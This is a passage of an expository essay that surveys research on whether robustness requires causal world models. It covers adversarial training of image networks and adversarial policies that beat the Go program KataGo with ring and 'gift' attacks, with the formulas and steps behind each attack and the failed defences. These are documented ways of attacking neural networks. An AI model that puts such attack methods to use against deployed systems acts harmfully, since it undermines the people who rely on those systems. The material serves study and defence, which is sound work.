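Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can produce internal models. Richens and Everitt cite research on a language model trained only to predict legal moves in Othello. The model had formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike those in its training. Othello has simple, fixed rules, so we can't infer from this how often the same thing happens with messier tasks.

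The theorems also don't establish whether researchers should start with robustness or with a causal model. Theorem 2 means that a sufficiently robust agent contains a causal model, and Theorem 3 means that a causal model is enough to make robust decisions, so researchers could start with either and obtain the other. Marcus would prefer to start with the model, as the planner in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) does. The planner treats an unknown shift as an intervention somewhere in its causal model and tracks how likely each possible state and shift is.

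Richens and Everitt draw a stronger conclusion, that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'". They argue that if a system controlling some process is capable and robust enough, people can always extract a causal model of the process from it. They discuss AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It is accurate, but other researchers found that it hadn't improved understanding of the underlying chemistry. AlphaFold may not meet Richens and Everitt's condition, since it can be extremely useful on the proteins scientists give it without being robust to every possible change in chemistry.

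### Where the variables come from

In the bus example, somebody had already decided that the world contains a road and a bus, and that the road can be open or closed and the bus late or on time. The theorems take such variables as given, and assume that the observer knows them in advance and that shifts change only their values.

A camera receives only pixels. To have anything like the variable "bus", a system must group together pictures that look very different and separate others that look alike. This is a large part of what it means to have a concept, and the theorems don't explain how a system does it. Researchers in causal representation learning try to find suitable variables in raw data. Richens and Everitt think their result justifies that research because it shows that strong robustness requires causal knowledge, but the result doesn't provide a method for finding the variables.

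They also acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover some shifts, including changes to the set of variables. The driverless pod might be such a change, as might most tasks at Chollet's level of extreme generalisation. The result is therefore more informative about systems that face new combinations of familiar things than about extreme generalisation.

### Agents whose actions change things

Most of what people want from agents involves changing the world, which the original theorems exclude. Ceriscioli and Mohan remove this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025). "Mediation" means that a decision affects the payoff through the environment, as when a driverless car changes lanes and alters the traffic it then has to drive through. They prove that agents that adapt to shifts must have learned a causal model in these cases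 too.

Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives more detail. It includes an example much like the bus bet, in which a change of decision at $5/7$ reveals a probability of 0.7. The method can recover the whole model from one robust agent, even if several agents share the environment. The model can then be used to work out the best policies for the other agents.

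The workshop version still requires the observer to know in advance all the variables, the payoff rule, and how the decision affects the variables it influences directly. The last requirement is significant because the original theorems left out those direct effects. The agent must also decide perfectly, although Ceriscioli and Mohan said they were working on imperfect agents. The number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and thirty variables with two values each have more than a billion combinations.

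### New goals in an unchanged world

An agent can also be general by pursuing many goals in one unchanging environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. It challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's idea that the world is its own best model and that an intelligent agent can therefore react to it directly without representing it.

They consider goals with up to $n$ steps and an agent whose chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Here $\delta$ is a failure rate relative to the best agent. Suppose that taking an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P$. An observer who gives the agent suitable goals can estimate this probability as $\hat P$, with an error of no more than

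$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The observer gives the agent either-or goals, such as having a maintenance robot either repair a machine, which takes several steps, or find an engineer. If the robot is good at pursuing such goals, its first action shows which option is more likely to succeed. The observer can work out the probabilities from many such choices.

If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501. Even an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate on 501-step goals reveals $P$ to within 0.1. Pursuing long goals at all therefore requires a fairly accurate model. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only pursues goals that its next action can achieve, its behaviour reveals nothing about these probabilities,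 even if the agent performs perfectly.

The researchers also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The models they extracted were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is better evidence about real learning than the 2024 simulation, though the environment was still tiny. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and whose environments or choices involve chance. It also proves that less general agents already contain enough information to compute a model.

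These models are weaker than causal ones. Suppose two things always change together from one moment to the next, and one causes the other. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal by predicting both, and it needs to know which is the cause only if somebody might interfere with one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

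This result counts somewhat against the view that general progress brings robustness automatically, because a system could in principle pursue any goal in the world it trained in and still fail when that world changes. It gives some support to Kohli's side, since robustness to every shift provides the knowledge needed for new goals. But the result compares two ideal agents, and real systems are far from either.

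### When nobody announces the shift

Real agents usually have to notice for themselves that something has changed. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to work out which environment it is in using only its own experience.

Suppose a driverless bus passes a warning sign and later reaches a junction that looks the same whether or not the bridge beyond it has collapsed. The bus should go straight on if the bridge is standing and turn if it isn't. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent does nearly as well as possible in both environments, its memory at the junction must differ between them.

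They also give a minimum for the difference. Suppose the bus always reaches the junction, the wrong choice loses 1 point, and the agent loses at most 0.1 points on average in either environment. If we ignore the discount on later rewards, the two distributions of memory states must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If the two environments were equally likely, someone who saw only the memory could tell which one the agent was in at least 90% of the time.

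But the agent only has to remember differences that affect what it should do. If turning were always the better choice, it could forget the sign. Yamin and colleagues can recover the probabilities of what happens next only by also assuming that the memory contains enough to predict the value of each action for a set of additional test goals. Because these goals are designed so that the values reveal what is likely to happen next, the assumption already supplies much of the model. For a limited set of environments, then, good performance proves that an agent can tell apart the ones that call for different actions, but this requires much less than a general model.

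### What would settle the question

The agent that wrongly believed 0.7 and 0.35 was still robust to a few shifts, so no theorem can show that such robustness always requires a correct causal model. The remaining question is whether agents trained for limited robustness tend to learn more than they need for it.

Researchers could test this in a simulated town with many variables and a known causal structure. They could train one group of agents to withstand shifts in a few variables, such as road closures, and train a second group on a wide range of ordinary tasks, using the same amount of data and computing power for each. They would then change variables that neither group had seen anyone change, give both groups new goals, and infer from their decisions what each had learned about the town.

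It would strongly support Kohli's thesis if the first group had the more accurate causal model, including for parts of the town where it had faced no shifts. If its model were accurate only where it had trained, that would support the sceptics. If the second group had the more accurate model, that would suggest that general training is more effective.

The town's designers would still have chosen its variables. To test whether agents can form their own concepts, the researchers would have to give them camera images instead of these variables, and then introduce something that the designers had no variable for either.

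## Whether adversarial training teaches concepts that transfer

Adversarial training works on raw pixels, so it doesn't need predefined concepts such as roads and buses. This makes it a fairly direct test of Kohli's thesis. Researchers train a network to withstand tiny changes to its input images, then check whether it has also improved at tasks they didn't train it for.

The evidence that adversarial training teaches concepts that transfer looks weaker now than it first did. Papers from 2019 and 2020 reported that adversarially trained networks used features people could recognise and learned new tasks better than ordinary networks did. Later comparisons with human vision gave mixed results, and the advantage on new tasks is hard to find in the larger models of 2025 and 2026.

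### The worst change within a limit

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took adversarial examples as a sign that networks were not learning "the underlying concepts in a robust manner". They proposed choosing a network's adjustable values, $\theta$, to minimise the same worst-case penalty that Carlini and colleagues later used:

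$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right],$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the picture $x$ and $S$ is the set of permitted changes.

Finding the exact worst change is too hard for a large network, so the training uses an approximate search. Suppose no pixel may change by more than 0.03. The search starts from a random point within that limit and calculates, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the penalty. It then moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction and pulls back any pixel that has gone past 0.03. In symbols, each step is

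$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step and $\Pi$ pulls the picture back within the limit. After several steps, the training adjusts the network to lower its penalty on the altered picture, which keeps its original label. The next search has to attack the adjusted network.

Mądry and colleagues' best networks were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks the team tried. The networks also had to be considerably larger than ordinary pictures alone would require.

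### Ten thousand weak clues

Robust networks are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed with a simple mathematical example that this loss of accuracy can be unavoidable.

Each case has a label $y$, either +1 or −1. One strong feature is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each a random number with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only about 51% of the time.

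Averaging the weak features cancels most of the randomness. The average has mean $0.03y$, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A model trained for accuracy will use the weak features and mostly ignore the strong one.

Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06. This is tiny compared with the normal variation in a weak feature, but it moves the mean of the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so the accuracy of the average drops from 99.9% to about 0.1%. The same shift can't turn a strong feature of +1 into −1, so a robust model relies on the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

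No model can be nearly perfect on ordinary data and also do well under attack. When the strong feature is +1 and the weak average is about −0.03, the right answer depends on whether the data has been attacked. In ordinary data, this combination arises when the strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time, and the right answer is −1. Under attack, it arises when the strong feature is right, which happens 95% of the time, and the right answer is +1. The model receives the same numbers in both situations, so it must give the same answer. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy it gives up can therefore add at most $95/5=19$ points under attack. A model with 99% ordinary accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and more data wouldn't help.

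It is less clear whether this describes real pictures. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. In ordinary data, a case with a strong feature of +1 and a weak average of −0.03 almost certainly has the label −1, so the attacker has arguably changed the right answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification, because pictures from different classes in standard collections are far enough apart for a network to be both accurate and robust. On that view, the lost accuracy results from faults in current training methods.

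Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve accuracy on ordinary images when there were few training examples, especially with handwritten digits, but reduced it when they used the full datasets.

### When the strong feature is a shortcut

The mathematics shows only that small changes can't reverse the strong feature, not that this feature is the concept and the weak ones are noise.

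Suppose the label is whether a vehicle is a bus. The strong feature could be a long body with a row of windows and a passenger door, which is at least part of what makes something a bus, or it could be the bus company's large logo. Both are plainly visible and both might match the label 95% of the time, so nothing in adversarial training favors one over the other. Similarly, doctors draw the surgical ink in the skin-lesion pictures in thick lines, so a network trained to ignore invisible changes could still use it.

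If the company paints over its logo, the robust model in the example can only guess, so its accuracy is 50%. The model that averages the weak features is still 99.9% accurate, as long as nobody attacks it. Adversarial training has made the robust model depend entirely on the logo, a shortcut that an ordinary model would mostly ignore.

A strong feature is a better candidate for the concept if it still matches the label when other things about the bus change, such as its paint or the street it is on. Testing this requires making those changes. Small pixel changes can't test it because they leave both the windows and the logo in place.

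### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this distinction a general form. They treat a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, it is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0.$$

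It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in S}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

In the worked example, the strong feature scores $0.95-0.05=0.90$ on the first measure and 0.84 after a shift of 0.06. Each weak feature scores 0.03 on the first measure and −0.03 after the same shift, so it is useful but not robust.

To show that real pictures contain such non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that looked wrong. They took a picture of, for example, a dog and chose another class at random, such as "cat". They changed the picture very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", though to a person it was still obviously a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels.

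The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the normal pictures. It should have learned nothing useful if adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of one network. In a harsher version, every class received a fixed wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled as cats. The network still scored 43.7%, even though the visible features now pointed consistently to the wrong answer.

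They also made a training set that contained mainly the features a robust network used. For each original picture, they took an unrelated one and changed it until the robust network's internal response to it matched its response to the original. A network trained on the changed pictures, without any training against attacks, was fairly accurate and fairly robust. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to make the pictures, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

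The journal *Distill* published a discussion of these findings. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that didn't exploit non-robust features, so some adversarial examples may be bugs after all, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Gabriel Goh found that a little information from robust features had leaked into the randomly relabelled pictures. Leakage can't explain the 43.7%, because in that experiment the robust features would have led the network to wrong answers. Another reply argued that invisible patterns are one kind of superficial pattern, and that adversarial training can make a network worse at handling others. In one experiment, it had reduced accuracy in simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that small pixel changes are only a small part of what networks should withstand.

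Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to networks packing many features into a limited space. But the relabelling experiments show that a network can get many right answers from patterns people can't see. This supports the sceptics' point that high accuracy doesn't show that a system has our concepts.

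The invisible patterns may still be useful. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may lack the eyesight or cognitive ability to notice them. A faint texture in an x-ray could be a real sign of disease, and a network that learned to ignore it would process images more as people do but make worse diagnoses.

### Turning a representation back into a picture

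Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at what robust networks respond to. Just before a network gives its answer, it has reduced the picture to a list of numbers, $R(x)$, which they call its representation. They took two pictures, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and changed the first until its representation matched that of the second:

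$$x_1'=x_1+\arg\min_\delta\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2.$$

With an ordinary network, the altered picture still looked like $x_1$, so the network gave almost the same representation to two pictures that would look unrelated to a person. With a robust network, the altered picture came to look like $x_2$.

Engstrom and colleagues trained their main networks to sort animals into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. The procedure also worked on pictures from classes absent from training, and even on patterned random images. When they increased one number in a robust network's representation, stripes or red limbs appeared in the picture. They trained the network only against small changes, but the effects extended much further, as Kohli's thesis would predict.

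Most of this evidence consists of pictures, which readers judge by eye. Recovering a picture from a representation is a poor test of whether a system has a concept, since a list of the original pixels would pass perfectly. To have the concept of a bus, a system must also treat very different pictures of buses as alike. The robust network does seem to retain what people notice, which would be useful to a system learning concepts.

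### Less accurate networks that learn new tasks better

Better features should make new tasks easier to learn. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* by adapting robust and ordinary networks trained on ImageNet to 12 image datasets. In one set of experiments, they froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its representations. In the other, they retrained the whole network on the new task.

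These are some of their results, as accuracy on the new task:

| New task | Frozen, ordinary | Frozen, robust | Retrained, ordinary | Retrained, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Types of aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Pet breeds | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

On average across all 12 collections, the robust networks did about 5 points better when frozen and less than 1 point better when retrained. More than half of the robust networks' advantage when frozen came from the two CIFAR collections.

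The robust networks achieved this despite being less accurate on ImageNet. One with 66.1% accuracy on ImageNet reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10 after retraining, while an ordinary network with 77.3% reached 97.5%. Salman and colleagues think accuracy and robustness help separately. Among networks trained with the same limit on changes to the images, those more accurate on ImageNet also did better on CIFAR-10.

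This is some of the best evidence for Kohli's thesis, because training against one narrow set of changes helped with tasks that had nothing to do with attacks. But the best limit on the size of those changes differed greatly between tasks. Limits about ten times larger worked best for the two CIFAR collections than for the others. CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels across, and when Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures in the other collections to the same size, the results for different tasks followed much more similar curves. A network that ignores fine detail loses little on pictures without any, but the same training could hurt its ability to tell two similar models of bus apart, since that might depend on a small badge.

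### The comparison with human learning

*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, 2020) had reported much the same result slightly earlier. The team retrained parts of four ImageNet networks on six new image collections, using between 100 and 25,600 training pictures and repeating each experiment many times, for 14,400 networks in all. Their best robust network did better than the ordinary one on all six collections, and its advantage was largest when there were few training pictures. That comes fairly close to intelligence in Chollet's sense, since the network acquired a new skill from less experience.

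A network trained on pictures with random noise also transferred better than an ordinary one, though not as well as an adversarially trained one, so not all of the gain depended on finding the worst change. The kind of limit on the changes mattered too. Utrera and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a robust ImageNet network did worse than an ordinary one on both CIFAR collections. That study limited the largest change to any single pixel, while Utrera and colleagues got their best results by limiting the overall size of the change.

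They also claimed that robust networks learn in a way consistent with human concept learning. For each CIFAR-10 test picture, they estimated which training picture had most influenced the network's answer. For one blue car, it was a similar blue car for the robust network and a red truck for the ordinary one. Overall, the most influential picture belonged to the right class 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% for the ordinary one. The two networks differed by only about 5 points in accuracy, too little to explain this gap.

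The result suggests that the robust network grouped pictures more sensibly, but the comparison with people goes too far. A nearest-neighbour program, which copies the label of the most similar picture it has stored, would pass this test whenever its answer was right, yet nobody would say it had learned the concept of a car. People also learn from similar examples, but they can use a concept when nothing similar is available, as they would with the driverless pod.

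### Closer to people in some ways

*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) compared networks with people on 17 kinds of altered or unusual pictures. In one kind, an object had the surface of something else, such as an elephant with a lion's fur. People usually identify the object by its shape, while ordinary networks usually go by its texture.

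The table shows how one standard design, ResNet-50, performed with and without adversarial training:

| Pictures | Ordinary | Robust | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 75.8% | 62.8% | not tested |
| Shape and texture in conflict (share naming the shape) | 17.4% | 44.0% | 77.6% |
| Silhouettes | 48.1% | 60.6% | 75.3% |
| Added noise | 38.0% | 26.1% | 55.4% |
| Changed contrast | 83.6% | 32.1% | 66.1% |

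The robust network relied more on shape, which may help explain why Taori and colleagues found such a large gain on paintings and sculptures. Its mistakes also resembled people's somewhat more closely. But it became far worse at recognizing objects when the contrast changed, even though contrast hardly affects what an object is. Its average over all 17 kinds of picture fell slightly, from 54.5% to 53.0%.

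The smallest transformer in the study, a newer kind of network, did better without any adversarial training. It averaged 68.9% on the same pictures, and adversarial training reduced this to 60.6%. Gavrikov and colleagues concluded that adversarial training alone isn't enough to make networks reason like people.

Comparisons with animal brains support the same conclusion. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine robust networks with recordings from two visual areas of the macaque brain. The similarity score was 0.27, slightly lower than for ordinary networks. The robust networks scored 0.69 when compared with each other, even though their designs differed. Adversarial training seems to lead networks towards a shared solution that differs from the one monkeys use.

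### Pictures that only a network treats as the same

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior* left readers to judge the reconstructed pictures for themselves. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested the results of a similar procedure on people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A metamer is an input that differs from another but produces the same response. The researchers made each model metamer by changing an artificial input until one layer of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a natural picture or sound. If the network grouped things as people do, people should recognise the metamer as the same kind of thing as the original.

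According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), the experiment covered more than a dozen vision networks, and people sorted the metamers into 16 classes. They could often recognise metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. Two networks for recognising spoken words gave the same result. Of the remedies the researchers tried, adversarial training made metamers most recognisable, but people still recognised them less reliably than the networks did.

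An adversarial example shows that a network distinguishes pictures that look the same to people, and a metamer shows that it can also treat pictures as the same when people see no resemblance. Having a concept requires avoiding both errors. Adversarial training directly penalises only the first, so it is rather encouraging that the training helped with metamers at all.

Metamers may make networks look stranger than they are, because the search returns only one of the many inputs that would produce the same response. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for such inputs differently and got much more recognisable pictures from the deep layers of ordinary networks, although it measured recognisability with other networks rather than people. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that deep-layer metamers of single networks were still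 unrecognisable. Matching several networks at once could produce natural-looking pictures, so some of the strangeness is specific to each network.

Newer work, including *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), also finds that a network can be robust without grouping things as people do. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examined the full range of images that a network assigns to a class. Even the most robust networks showed only "sparks of alignment" with human perception, and only for some classes.

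### The larger models of 2025 and 2026

Salman and colleagues' networks had learned from ImageNet alone and needed labelled examples of each new task. CLIP and similar models can attempt a new task without labelled examples, which is a more demanding test of transfer. They compare a picture with the written names of the possible classes and choose the closest match, a method called zero-shot classification.

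Retraining an ordinary CLIP model against attacks makes it robust with relatively little compute, but it tends to damage transfer. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that two such methods seemed to work well on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs, by about 50 and 45 percentage points. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tested robust versions of CLIP on 13 datasets and found that they had somewhat lower ordinary accuracy but performed much better under attack.

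*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that the retraining data weakens CLIP and limits how far its robustness carries over. Researchers usually retrain the model on a single labelled collection, which is very unlike the captioned web pictures it first learned from. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026), a robust CLIP model served as the teacher for another model. The second model improved on the collection the teacher had been retrained on, but its performance on several others fell drastically, which looks a lot like the narrow skill that Chollet describes.

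*Double Visual Defense* trained a CLIP model against attacks from the beginning, on varied web data, which is more expensive than retraining an existing model. Its zero-shot accuracy on unaltered pictures was about as good as that of ordinary CLIP models, or better, so the large loss of accuracy in the retrained models is avoidable. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a private dataset, so the comparison wasn't fully matched, and a small advantage could come from the data.

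Robustness can also carry over to new tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer and a family of artificial tasks. After adversarial training on some of the tasks, the model resists attacks on new ones as well as possible, without further adjustment. Ordinary training doesn't achieve this even with unlimited data. But resisting attacks on a new task doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned it any better, whereas Salman and colleagues found an advantage in ordinary accuracy.

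*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) trained CLIP to resist attacks on ImageNet pictures, using written descriptions as well as class names. Training with descriptions of an object's properties made the model more robust on 16 other image datasets than training with names alone, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed high. This resembles the teacher in the scooter example, who explains what a car is instead of just pointing at more cars.

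The transfer advantage that adversarial training showed in 2020 has not clearly held in larger models. Adversarial retraining that uses little compute often reverses it, and models trained adversarially from the start transfer about as well as ordinarily trained ones. This may be because varied web data already makes a network less likely to rely on the quirks of a single dataset, leaving adversarial training with less to correct.

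### A fairer comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of adversarial training. It uses far more computing power than ordinary training because it repeats the search for every batch of pictures. An ordinary network might transfer just as well if it were trained with the same amount of computing power.

Researchers could train three large image-text models from scratch on the same captioned pictures. They would train one against attacks, one with random noise of the same size, and one in the ordinary way, but for long enough to use as much computing power as the adversarial one. They would decide in advance how much an attack could change a picture, because choosing the best limit for each task favours the robust model.

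They would also remove every tram from the training pictures and make sure nearly every bus carried a large logo. After training, they would give each model five labelled pictures of trams and test it on trams in unfamiliar colours, toy trams and trams seen from above. They would also test it on buses without logos and on other vehicles with the bus company's logo added. People would take the same tests and also try to recognise each model's metamers.

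If the adversarially trained model learned about trams faster than the other models and relied less on the logo, that would be strong evidence that adversarial training teaches something close to concepts. If it learned faster but was just as easily misled by the logo, the training would have produced better features without separating concepts from visible shortcuts. If the ordinary model caught up when given the same computing power, the results of 2020 would mostly reflect the narrow data and small networks of the time.

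## Whether success at a task shows that the concept was learned

Nobody can write down exactly what makes something a bus, so it is hard to tell whether a network has learned the concept or only features that usually go with it. In the board game Go, by contrast, the rules determine which stones a player can capture, so researchers can compare a program's judgement with the right answer. They have also spent several years watching what happens when developers try to fix one well-known failure.

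### A ring of stones

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, normally can't be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

KataGo is the strongest Go program with publicly available code, and it normally plays far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search through possible continuations checks those suggestions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's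 network to predict its replies.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass when the scoring rules favoured the adversary, which then passed too and ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. KataGo learned nothing from this change, but the adversary lost all 1,000 test games against it.

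They then trained a second adversary against the repaired program. This one gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

KataGo's search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players, yet it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

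The adversary is so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. The attack also worked when the bot started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator offers part of an explanation. A false eye looks like an eye but may fail to protect its group. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This rule of thumb breaks down for groups that form a loop, which can survive with two eyes that both look false. Loops are rare in KataGo's training games, so its network seems to judge them by patterns that work for ordinary groups. If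 so, it is relying on a shortcut, though an unusually good one. Wu says these shapes can fool people at first too, but people usually understand them quickly once someone explains.

The contest was somewhat unfair to KataGo, because the adversary played an enormous number of practice games against an opponent that couldn't adapt. A professional who had to play the same way forever might also have weaknesses that a patient opponent could find. But this only explains how the adversary found the weakness, not why KataGo had it. KataGo could not judge the ring correctly, although amateurs can learn to.

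### Three ways to defend the program

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against it, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

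*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again after KataGo had trained on many more such positions. A new ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that it won 27% at 65,536 visits. Wu added positions from this attack to the training data too, but the researchers then found another attack, with a larger, oblong ring, that won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

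For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of an arms race. In each round they trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. This is adversarial training with games instead of altered pictures. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each adversary it had practised on.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network, which works mostly on small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the convolutional design had caused the weakness, replacing it should have removed the weakness. The new program played about as well as top human players but was still vulnerable.

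The table gives the adversary's share of wins. Before any of these defences, the original attack won about 97% of games at 4,096 visits.

| Defence | Attacks already known | New attack trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 0% | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% (65,536 visits) |
| Transformer network | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

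### Known cases or the concept

All nine adversaries in the arms race used a ring, but they varied its size, its position and, above all, the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say a person would hardly notice these differences and find all the versions about equally easy to handle. A program that had learned the concept should also handle them about equally well, but KataGo learned to beat one version and then lost to the next.

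KataGo did learn a little more than the exact cases in its training. Another new attack won 81% of games against the final version of KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack had quickly carried over to deeper search. Tseng and colleagues also had to use about 18 times as much computing power for the attacks as for the defence. So the training made the remaining failures harder to find and exploit but left many in place.

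In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains why rings of stones vary so much. A ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none, and the stones inside can be dead, alive or undecided. Some are also in a race with an outside group to capture first. These possibilities multiply. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play covers them fairly well, and what the network learns from them doesn't carry over enough to rings.

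Patching KataGo closely resembles patching the copying network, which needed a separate patch for every new digit. Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. The patches may well be enough for someone who wants a dependable Go partner.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't use a ring. Go's superko rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones in a position where this rule then stops it from taking one back. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's developer tried different versions of the superko rule in such positions and found that the network's predictions didn't change, even though the rule decided the outcome. The network's input shows which moves the rule forbids, but the network had apparently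 learned that the rule almost never matters. Comparing its predictions under different rules exposed this directly, as Kohli hoped tests of generalisation would.

The evidence from the network's internal activity is less clear. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The network's internal activity differed between them mainly in a few signals. Training on ring positions changed those signals in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This suggests that the training changed something connected with rings in general, though one pair of positions isn't enough to tell how far the change extends.

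A later design may have gone further. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers so the network could combine local detail with a view of the whole board. They trained this network and an ordinary convolutional one on a million games between strong human players. Wang and colleagues' adversary played both networks from 24 positions that already contained rings. It beat the ordinary network in 70.44% of games and the mixed one in 23.91%.

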